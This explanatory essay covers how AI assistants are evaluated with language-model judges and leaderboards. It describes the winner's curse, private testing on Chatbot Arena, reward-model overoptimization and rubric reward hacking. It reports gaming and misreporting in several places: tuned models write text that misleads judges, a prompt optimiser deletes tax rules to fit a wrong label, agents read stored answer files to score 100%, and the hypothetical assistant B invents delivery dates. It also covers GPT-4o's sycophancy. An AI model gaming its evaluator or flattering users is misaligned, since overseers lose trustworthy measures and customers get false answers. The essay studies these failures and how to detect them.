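Suppose the variants' true pass rates have a standard deviation of 1 point and the errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 2 points. True differences then account for 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%, of the variance in scores. The top-scoring of 27 variants will score about 4.5 points above the average variant, but its true pass rate will be only about 0.9 points above average.

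The bank can check whether the errors are luck by testing the winner on new conversations. If they are, the winner's lead over the average variant should fall to about 0.9 points. The bank should retest only the winner, because retesting the top five and keeping the highest score would again make the choice depend partly on luck.

Retesting on new conversations won't correct the winner's score if the errors come from the judge. Suppose the judge scores some variants too high or too low because of their style, and these biases have a standard deviation of 2 points. The winner would then lead by about 4.5 points on the new conversations too, because its style would still raise its score. The bank would need specialists' labels to find out that only 0.9 of those points are real.

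The vendor can estimate the variance due to real differences between the variants by subtracting the variance that luck should cause from the variance of the scores. Here, that gives 5 − 4 = 1. But with only 27 variants, the margin of error on the scores' variance is about 2.7, so the scores would be compatible with no real differences.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The number 27 comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. Arena published scores only for released versions, so a company could test many variants and release the one that voters liked best.

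The researchers found the variants by collecting 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asking the anonymous models who had made them. The models sometimes answer wrongly, so the counts are estimates. The researchers attributed 10 private models to Google and found none from academic laboratories. They couldn't see the private scores, so they don't know how much Meta gained. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

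The Llama 4 model on the leaderboard also differed from the one people could download. Arena said in a statement, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the downloadable version as a separate entry.

To measure the effect of luck, Singh and colleagues submitted the same small Cohere model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between the two copies. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the confidence intervals of the two scores overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. A company that picks the higher of two scores still benefits from that noise. The researchers also submitted two different variants of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097 with nine models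 between them. At least some of that gap probably reflects a real difference between the variants.

Singh et al. and LMArena roughly agree on how much luck can add to the best score. Singh et al. calculate that a score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6.3 points. The best of 27 equally good variants would therefore gain about 2.00 standard errors, or 13 points. For 50 variants, Singh et al. give a gain of 17.7 points, but their approximation, √(2 ln K) for K variants, is too high when K is this small. The exact expected gain is about 14 points, and LMArena puts it at about 11. Arena scores work like chess ratings, and a model with a 10-point lead should win about 51.4% of its battles. These gains are therefore a small advantage in battles, but they can move a model several places where scores are close together.

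Singh and colleagues disagree with LMArena about variants that truly differ. In their simulation, testing 20 such variants raises the best score by about 50 points (100 in an earlier version of the paper). *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena's technical reply to the earlier version, objects that the simulation mixes luck with real differences, and that helping companies find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. The objection is strong. In one of Singh and colleagues' own examples, the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. With 3,000 votes each, real differences account for 400 / (400 + 40), or about 91%, of the variance in measured scores, so voters really would prefer the chosen variant.

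Private testing can still mislead people who use the leaderboard to compare developers. A company that tests 20 variants and publishes only the best score can rank above a company whose models are better on average but which submits only one. Willison adds that by keeping the other scores private, Arena hides how well a company is doing at building useful models. Arena's voters may also prefer a different variant from the one a bank's customers would prefer.

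Singh and colleagues also found large differences in access to data. They estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights received 29.7% between them. To test how much this data helps, they trained three versions of a small model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples coming from Arena. On Arena-Hard, these versions won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons against Llama 3.1 8B, respectively, but scores on MMLU did not improve. LMArena replies that Arena-Hard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the result may not apply to human votes. It also says that, under a policy it published in March 2024, all companies may test as many variants as LMArena's capacity allows.

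Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), companies can still test several variants and receive the results privately. If a company releases one of them, Arena marks its score as preliminary until it has enough new votes. New votes reduce the effect of luck, but slowly if the old votes still count. If a score combined 3,000 votes from private testing with 2,000 new ones, 60% of the original inflation would remain, or about 7 of LMArena's 11 points. A score based only on the new votes would not include this inflation.

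### When a judge replaces the voters

Repeated attempts can gain more when a language model does the judging. Messing used the formula for the expected highest score, with the noise from his model of evaluation error, to estimate how many points a developer would gain by submitting 27 variants and reporting the best:

| How the battles are scored | Gain in Messing's sample | Projected gain with 3,464 votes per model |
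|---|---|---|
| Human votes | 45 points | 10 points |
| One judge with one prompt | 56 points | 41 points |
| Average of three judges and five prompts | 32 points | 7 points |

The sample had 4,676 battles, with a median of only 163 per model, so chance had a large effect on the results. The last column uses the median number of votes a model has when it joins the real leaderboard. More votes reduce only the chance variation from sampling, so most of the gain with a single judge and prompt remains.

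The 41 points apply when each attempt can have a different judge or prompt, for example when a developer runs a public benchmark itself and tries several settings. If the organiser uses one judge and one prompt for everyone, identical variants will get the same error from that judge and prompt, and picking the best will gain less. The 7 points may be too optimistic because we calculated them by assuming that all the remaining error shrinks as votes accumulate. If all three judges favour the same style, a developer can still gain by submitting variants in different styles.

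### Correcting a leaderboard for luck

A leaderboard with many entries has a winner's curse even if every developer submits only once. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) measured it on 14 benchmarks. One was SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI systems can fix 500 real software problems. Two of its 173 entries tied for first place with 79.2%.

Their method treats the 500 tasks as a sample of all the tasks the benchmark could have used. It draws 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and ranks all the entries again on this smaller set. It then subtracts the new winner's score on all 500 tasks from that entry's score on the smaller set. The average difference over 5,000 draws shows how much luck adds to the winner's score in a test of 268 tasks. Luck matters less in a larger test, so the method multiplies this average by √(268/500), or about 0.73, to get the correction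 for the full benchmark.

Drawing 500 tasks each time works badly when entries are nearly tied, because the new rankings are too likely to repeat small gaps that arose by chance in the original scores. Smaller draws are noisier, so those gaps matter less. Every entry is ranked on the same draw, so the method also accounts for tasks that are easy or hard for most entries.

The correction lowered the scores of the two leaders on SWE-bench Verified by 0.90 points, to 78.3%. The third entry's score fell from 78.8% to 78.2%, so the leaders' margin over it shrank from 0.4 points to 0.1. The top score on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.90 points.

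The same draws show how certain each rank is. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third entry in 26.4%. Xu and colleagues give each entry a rank interval, a range that covers its position in at least 80% of the draws. Both leaders' intervals ran from 1st to 6th. They then group entries into tiers, starting from the top. An entry joins the current tier if its interval and those of all the tier's members share at least one rank. The leading tier had 13 entries, and would have had 24 with 95% intervals.

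The correction ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points across benchmarks. The largest was on a test of instruction following with only 50 tasks, where 19 of the 81 models shared the leading tier. Twelve of the 14 benchmarks had more than one model in their leading tier. If the models are closely matched, halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks.

To check the method, Xu and colleagues ranked the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. In a simulation with known true scores, it cut the average overstatement from 1.41 points to 0.21. The typical error of an individual winner's score fell only from 1.97 to 1.55, so any one winner's corrected score can still be well off.

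A team can also build rank intervals by testing each pair of models for a significant difference. If one of five assistants on a dashboard is significantly better than B and two are significantly worse, B's rank interval is 2nd to 3rd. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) uses this approach, with stricter tests to account for the number of comparisons. In simulations where some models were truly tied, its intervals contained the true ranks 98% of the time, compared with 66% for intervals from ordinary resampling.

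None of these methods can detect a biased judge. Suppose the bank scores 10,000 conversations with the judge that gives B an undeserved lead of 3.4 points. B would come first in almost every draw, so the correction for luck would be close to zero and B would be alone in the top tier, although A is truly 4 points better. The 0.09-point correction for WildBench, a benchmark that uses a language model as its judge, means that luck added little to the winner's score, but the judge could still be biased.

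Xu and colleagues warn that their method doesn't account for variation between repeated runs of the judge or for selective reporting. If a developer tests 27 variants and publishes one, the other 26 aren't in the table, so the method can't correct for them.

### Choosing one answer from several

A team can also use a judge to choose between answers. For example, the bank could have A write four replies to each customer and send the one with the highest mark. A judge that agrees well with specialists overall may still choose badly, as in this example:

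| | Specialists' rating | Judge's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question, first reply | 90 | 80 |
| Easy question, second reply | 85 | 85 |
| Hard question, first reply | 40 | 30 |
| Hard question, second reply | 35 | 35 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.98, because the scores in both are high for the easy question and low for the hard one. But the judge gives the worse reply the higher score on both questions.

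*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports a milder version of this in real data. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts on a scale of 0 to 100. Across all answers, its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference ratings that came with the data. The correlation fell to 0.27 when Landesberg compared only answers to the same prompt, by subtracting each prompt's average from both the scores and the ratings.

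Landesberg then measured how much the judge's choices helped:

share of possible gain = (judge's choice − random choice) / (best choice − random choice)

Each term is the average rating of the answers chosen that way. The judge captured only 21% of the possible gain. It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. The reference ratings only approximate quality, so some of the judge's apparent mistakes may be errors in the ratings.

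Ties caused much of the problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 different marks, and it gave both answers the same mark in 67% of pairs. When answers tie for the highest mark, the choice between them is random.

Asking the judge which of two answers is better, instead of having it mark each one separately, avoids most ties. On 7,000 pairs, this reduced ties from 60% to 4% and raised the share of the possible gain achieved from 21% to 61%. In 3,662 of the pairs, the judge had given both answers the same mark although their reference ratings differed. When it compared these answers directly, it nearly always chose one, and its choice was right 78.5% of the time.

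The 61% figure is for choosing between two answers, and 500 of the pairs were easy because they included a deliberately unhelpful answer. The results for four answers were mixed. In an analysis that used the available comparisons, the share rose from 21% to 51%, but few prompts had a complete set of comparisons. In stricter tests that compared every pair and accounted for the extra judging, comparing answers did worse than marking each one separately, with both judges tested. The bank should therefore test the exact procedure it plans to use.

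The choice of judge also matters. On a sample of 500 prompts, GPT-5.2 (within-prompt correlation 0.70) captured 69% of the possible gain, while Llama 3.3 70B (0.23) captured only 19%. Fitting a calibration curve to the scores barely changed the share of the gain captured on average, because it keeps the answers in the same order.

A test with some very bad answers can make a judge look much better than it is. When Landesberg included the unhelpful answers, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and the share of the possible gain achieved rose from 21% to 67%, although the judge was no better at separating similar answers. The bank should test its judge on replies as similar to each other as the ones it will choose between.

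Specialists or a different judge should measure the result of picking the highest-marked reply. Suppose the true quality of A's replies to one question has a standard deviation of 10 points out of 100, and the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 20. Picking the highest-marked of four replies would raise the judge's mark by about 23 points on average but true quality by less than 5. If the same judge then marked the chosen replies for the dashboard, the dashboard would show the whole 23-point gain.

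## Tuning prompts and models on the judge's score

A vendor who picks the highest of 27 scores is choosing among fixed variants, but one who tunes on the judge's score keeps making new ones, each built on the version that has scored best so far. Some edits raise the score by improving the answers, and others only by exploiting the judge's mistakes. Exploiting a mistake is often quicker. B's vendor can add "always give the customer a firm date" to the prompt in a minute, whereas connecting B to the courier's tracking data might take a month.

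### How the bias grows

Before any tuning, the judge passes 95% of B's good answers and 30% of its bad ones. If the vendor turns one bad answer in every hundred replies into a good one, B's score rises by 0.65 points. If the vendor instead gets the judge to pass 40% of the bad answers, the score rises by 2.4 points, as much as if the vendor had turned 3.7 bad answers in every hundred replies into good ones.

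Suppose the vendor tunes B for five rounds. The last column corrects the score using the error rates the bank measured before tuning began.

| Round | True rate | Good answers passed | Bad answers passed | Score | Judge bias | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 76% | 95% | 30% | 79.4% | +3.4 points | 76.0% |
| 1 | 78% | 96% | 35% | 82.6% | +4.6 points | 80.9% |
| 2 | 79% | 97% | 45% | 86.1% | +7.1 points | 86.3% |
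| 3 | 79% | 98% | 55% | 89.0% | +10.0 points | 90.7% |
| 4 | 77% | 98% | 70% | 91.6% | +14.6 points | 94.7% |
| 5 | 73% | 99% | 80% | 93.9% | +20.9 points | 98.3% |

In round 1, the vendor mostly fixes a fault in how B reads delivery records. Later edits make B sound more certain. By round 4, when B lacks the information to answer a customer, it invents an answer instead of transferring them to a human as it used to. The score rises in every round, but quality levels off after round 2 and then falls below its starting point.

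Before tuning, the corrected score is exact and puts A (at 80%) ahead of B. After one round, it puts B ahead. By round 5, the corrected score is further from the truth than the raw score, because the correction still divides by a J of 0.65 when the judge's J on B's answers has fallen to 0.19. The check Landesberg and Narayan recommend for new models would catch a bias this large, but only if the bank treats every tuned version as a new model.

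As J falls, a vendor who follows the score also has less reason to improve the answers. After round 5, a real improvement of one point would add only 0.19 points to B's score.

### The first measurements of the curve

Three OpenAI researchers measured this rise and fall in 2022, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and called its marks the "gold" score. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, then optimised GPT-3 models against the smaller models' scores. They did this either by picking the best of n answers or by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. The gold scores fitted two formulas:

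best of n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here d measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's (it is the square root of the KL divergence), and the gold score starts at 0. A larger α means a faster initial improvement, and a larger β means an earlier decline. With best of n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to 0 at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

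Larger reward models and more training data led to better gold scores. A penalty for moving away from the original model had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

A likely explanation for the fall in quality is that the model has started giving answers that the small reward model consistently overrates. Luck alone probably can't explain it, because random errors usually shrink the gain from choosing high scores without reversing it.

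An imperfect score doesn't always produce this curve. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that tuning does no harm if the judge overrates every answer by the same amount. Wahi also warns against measuring risk by the distance from the original model. A one-line instruction can lead a model to an exploit, while a long addition to its prompt may hardly change its behaviour.

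*Chasing the Tail* (2025) is a better guide to the risk. It argues that the result of optimisation depends on how accurate the score is among the best answers, because optimisation moves a model towards high-scoring answers. The bank measured its judge's 89% agreement with specialists on B's ordinary answers, which may be quite unlike the ones B gives after five rounds of tuning.

### Training against newer judges

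In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer medical and scientific questions. A judge model scored each answer against a rubric written for that question, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria the answer met. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the same answers with the same rubrics, but training never used the panel's scores.

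Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the model had newly met according to its training judge, and counted how many of these passes the whole panel rejected:

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

So with the weak judge, most of the later "progress" was not recognised by any panel member. The most common mistake was to pass a criterion that asked for two things when the answer contained only one. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but both made the same kinds in similar proportions throughout training. A team could therefore look for these mistakes before training and split any criterion that contains an "and".

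On the medical benchmark HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended.

Optimisation seems to have kept working here, but HealthBench also marks answers with rubrics. The panel's models chose the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but chose the original model's on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

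The rubrics probably explain much of this. About 90% of their weight was for things an answer should contain, and less than 9% was for making true claims or leaving out something undesirable. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of the claims were wrong. Overall quality fell by 0.95 points with the strong judge and 2.26 with the weak one, so a better judge helped, but it couldn't penalise faults that the rubric didn't mention. Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one model per setup for the main comparison, and they measured quality with language models, whose ratings may favour brevity more than patients' ratings would.

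A judge that reasons before it marks can be harder to exploit, but the results can be more misleading. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used gpt-oss-120b as the "gold" judge, a stand-in for the truth, and trained smaller judges to agree with it. When they tuned models against small judges that scored without reasoning, the models' scores from the gold judge rose and then fell, while most of the models reached the top mark from those small judges. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it.

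With small judges that had learned to reason like the gold judge, the gold judge's scores kept rising as well. Liu and colleagues read the answers of one model trained with these judges, based on Llama 3.1 8B. In more than 100 examples, the model consistently failed to do what the user asked and wrote text that misled the judge into approving. The same model scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of a newer version of Arena-Hard, slightly above DeepSeek-R1, although that benchmark used a different judge, GPT-4.1. Another version of Llama 3.1 8B, trained with a judge that compared two answers at a time, scored 90.8% with similar tricks. Tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B did not do as well, which the researchers attributed to the base models.

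An answer can even earn a high score without responding to the question. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, ICLR 2025) describes a "model" that gave the same irrelevant answer to every question. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares each answer with one from a baseline model, it achieved a win rate of 86.5%, even after the benchmark's correction for answer length. Ordinary tuning may never produce such an extreme case.

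Using a judge to improve answers can still work well. Laura Dietz, a computer scientist at the University of New Hampshire, notes in *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* that people rated search results as better after a language-model judge reordered them. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) reports that answers consistently improved both when a judge picked the best of several and when its comments were used to revise them. These methods apply a judge's opinion once or a few times, whereas training applies it over hundreds of steps, so they may stay within the range where a higher score still means a better answer.

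### An agent that learned the judge's phrasing

Tuning a prompt can exploit a judge as effectively as training a model can. In a second paper from September 2026, *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi describes several months of running self-improving agents that reviewed contracts, checked legal compliance and assessed code. One language model rewrote an agent's prompt, another judged the results, and the system kept the changes that raised the score.

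In one compliance task, the judge compared the agent's explanations with those of human reviewers, and favoured explanations that used certain terms. Although nobody had told the optimiser about this preference, it added a standard preamble full of those terms to every explanation. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no more precise at finding faulty clauses.

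The optimiser also changed the prompt to fit errors in the reference labels. A bug had marked a contract as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The agent lost marks for correctly reporting the omission, so the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt. The wrong label therefore removed a useful ability, whereas on a dashboard that only compares models it would have lowered the agent's score by one mark.

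Wahi also tried to improve a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. It went through six versions, tested on 54 software repositories:

| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact matches with reference scores | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions, to reduce leniency | 24 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
| 3 | Maximum scores for code with memory leaks | 25 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
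| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Maximum scores for a similar fault in user interfaces | 23 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

Only the last change clearly helped, and it did not alter the rubric's wording. When a judge has to give the score first, it may pick a number and then justify it. Wahi concludes that restricting what a judge can do works better than giving it advice.

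The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Round 6 beat the original by three repositories, and rounds 2 to 5 were within two of the original, so most of these differences could be chance. All the models also came from one family. Still, putting the reasons first takes little effort, and any team can test it.

Wahi acknowledges that the reference scores are another weakness. Engineers scored only 15 of the repositories, and a model tuned to match the engineers scored the other 39. The judge agreed with the reference scores on 80% of a set of 15 repositories used for tuning. If those are the 15 the engineers scored, the judge matched about 12 of them but only about 16 of the other 39, or 41%. In that case, either the team fitted the judge's prompt too closely to the 15, or the model scored the rest poorly.

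Fitting a rubric to known outcomes may reduce the errors that tuning exploits. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) used tasks in which software could check whether an agent had succeeded, and repeatedly revised a judge's rubric to agree with those results. On new customer-service tasks, the judge passed 11.5% of failed attempts, compared with 17.3% for a judge with a generic rubric. The difference was three cases, and overall agreement did not improve significantly.

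### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed the company's tests.

The update included a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

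OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It decided to trust the users' response, and later called this "the wrong call". It completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

The case resembles this pattern because OpenAI trained the model partly on a proxy, users' immediate approval, and then relied on similar signals to decide whether the model had improved. An agreeable answer could do well in both training and evaluation. According to an earlier statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

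But the ratings came from people, so the model wasn't exploiting a language-model judge. OpenAI also changed several things at once and published no measurements from successive stages of training, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings, or whether quality rose before it fell.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when user trials looked good, and planned an early trial that users could join to give feedback.

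OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company then scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of conversations, the score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. This drop is weak evidence by itself, because training on a score usually improves it. The results of early trials with real users are more convincing. Sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones, although the system card doesn't specify whether people or a model did the scoring.

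### Checks that software can verify

The bank can write programs that check every delivery date in B's replies against the customer's record, and every action reported in them against the system's log. Confident wording doesn't affect these checks, so they would stop the invented dates in the bank's example.

Automatic checks also catch edits that do harm by accident. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) used software to test whether models followed content and citation rules when answering from documents. Adding some general-purpose rules to the prompt cut Qwen 2.5's passes from 26 out of 30 to 9. Stricter formatting instructions, however, helped the models extract data. A vendor who tested only data extraction could have missed such a drop.

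In Wahi's system, a failed automatic check overrides any approval from a language model. Over about 50 rounds, the system rejected or reversed 13 changes. Six of them had passed the initial checks and received a model's approval, but then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%.

The system also includes "canary" cases, which an agent can pass only by cheating. Wahi's team discovered their value by accident, when some agents scored 100% on 47 contract cases by reading answers stored in files. One of those cases had an absurd reference answer that no proper analysis could produce. Without access to the files, the score was 68.1%.

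These checks cover only the faults somebody thought of. B could pass the date check by never giving a date, but that would not satisfy the customer.

### A separate judge for reporting

The bank could let vendors tune against one judge and use another for the dashboard. An edit that exploits a weakness in the tuning judge would raise the dashboard score only if the dashboard's judge had the same weakness. This worked for Mahmoud and colleagues, whose panel exposed the weak judge's mistakes.

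Checking the tuned models with a second judge failed for Liu and colleagues, perhaps partly because the small judges had learned from the gold judge's own reasoning. When the researchers trained judges without that reasoning, the tuned models no longer fooled the gold judge. But two of the tuned models still misled GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. Choosing unrelated judges reduces the risk, but people should also read some of the highest-scoring answers. In this experiment, doing so revealed a problem that two strong judges had missed.

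Keeping some conversations away from the optimiser is also useful, but it catches overfitting to the tuning cases rather than errors in the judge. On Wahi's largest test, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases used for tuning and by 10.5 points on 19 others, which Wahi treats as evidence of real improvement. However, the second figure represents only two cases, and a language model judged both sets. An agent that had learned phrases that raise the judge's scores would have improved on both sets too, and only marks from a different source can rule this out.

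The reporting judge also has to stay secret. *Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) deliberately tuned a question-answering system to a judge. The system reached near-perfect scores when it had been given or could predict parts of the evaluation, such as the judge's prompt or the list of facts a good answer should contain.

Even when a test is secret, a vendor learns something about it from each result it sees. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues model a developer who learns from a random selection of tasks in each round. The developer's choices can drift from what society needs, up to a limit that grows in proportion to m / (m + N), where N is the number of possible tasks and m is the number revealed so far. With 1,000 possible tasks and ten revealed per round, the limit reaches 9% of its maximum after ten rounds and 50% after 100. The researchers find that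 an evaluator can counter this drift by continually adding tasks based on outside feedback, such as new complaints from the bank's customers.

Dietz thinks that no automated safeguard can last, because a developer can copy any feature of an evaluator into a system, including a panel of judges or randomly varied prompts. As more developers do so, the leaderboard increasingly ranks systems by how closely they imitate the judge. Dietz illustrates the circularity with BM25, an old keyword search method, which gets a perfect score if "relevant" means whatever BM25 puts in its top 20 results.

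The argument is a sound warning about what can happen, but it doesn't establish how quickly. A secret judge that scores one release a year could remain useful for a long time, but using it to pick the winner of every tuning round makes it a second tuning judge.

### Fresh labels and a rule for stopping

Dietz's remedy is to collect new human judgements of the current systems in every cycle, because a developer can't build those judgements into a system in advance. A model trained on old human labels can predict many of the new ones, but the new labels will show where it is wrong.

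The labels must also measure the right thing. People who tried the GPT-4o update gave fresh opinions of it, and those opinions helped to mislead OpenAI. A bank customer may be delighted when B promises delivery in three days, but a specialist with the record open can see that B made up the delivery time.

A fairly small sample can expose a large bias. With 200 new labels after round 4, the bank could measure B's judge bias of 14.6 points to within about 5.5 points, which is enough to show that it has grown from 3.4. But the bank could measure B's true pass rate only to within about 6 points, which is too imprecise to detect the fall from 79% to 77%. The bank should therefore treat a growing bias as a reason to stop, without waiting for proof that the answers have become worse.

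The judge's score can't show when to stop training. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, the training judge's score peaked at or near the end, even when the panel's score had peaked much earlier. They suggest a signal that needs no judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and software calculates how much less likely the model would have been to write them without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the model learns what the rubric asks for. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the panel's peak, so stopping there would have been reasonable. But a model can learn a bad rubric as easily as a good one, so this signal can't replace the specialists.

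The bank could also test how quickly tuning exploits a known bias in its judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a judge a known bias to study how training exploits it. The bank could add a small bonus for bulleted summaries to a copy of its judge, then count how many rounds pass before B's prompt includes an instruction to use bullets. That would give it a rough idea of how often to collect new labels.

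For the real tuning, the bank should set the stopping rule before the first round. For example, specialists could label 200 new answers after every second round, and if the judge's bias has risen by more than 5 points, the bank would stop and go back to the last version that passed. It should then compare that version with A on a different set of conversations, because the labels that helped to choose a version tend to overstate its quality.
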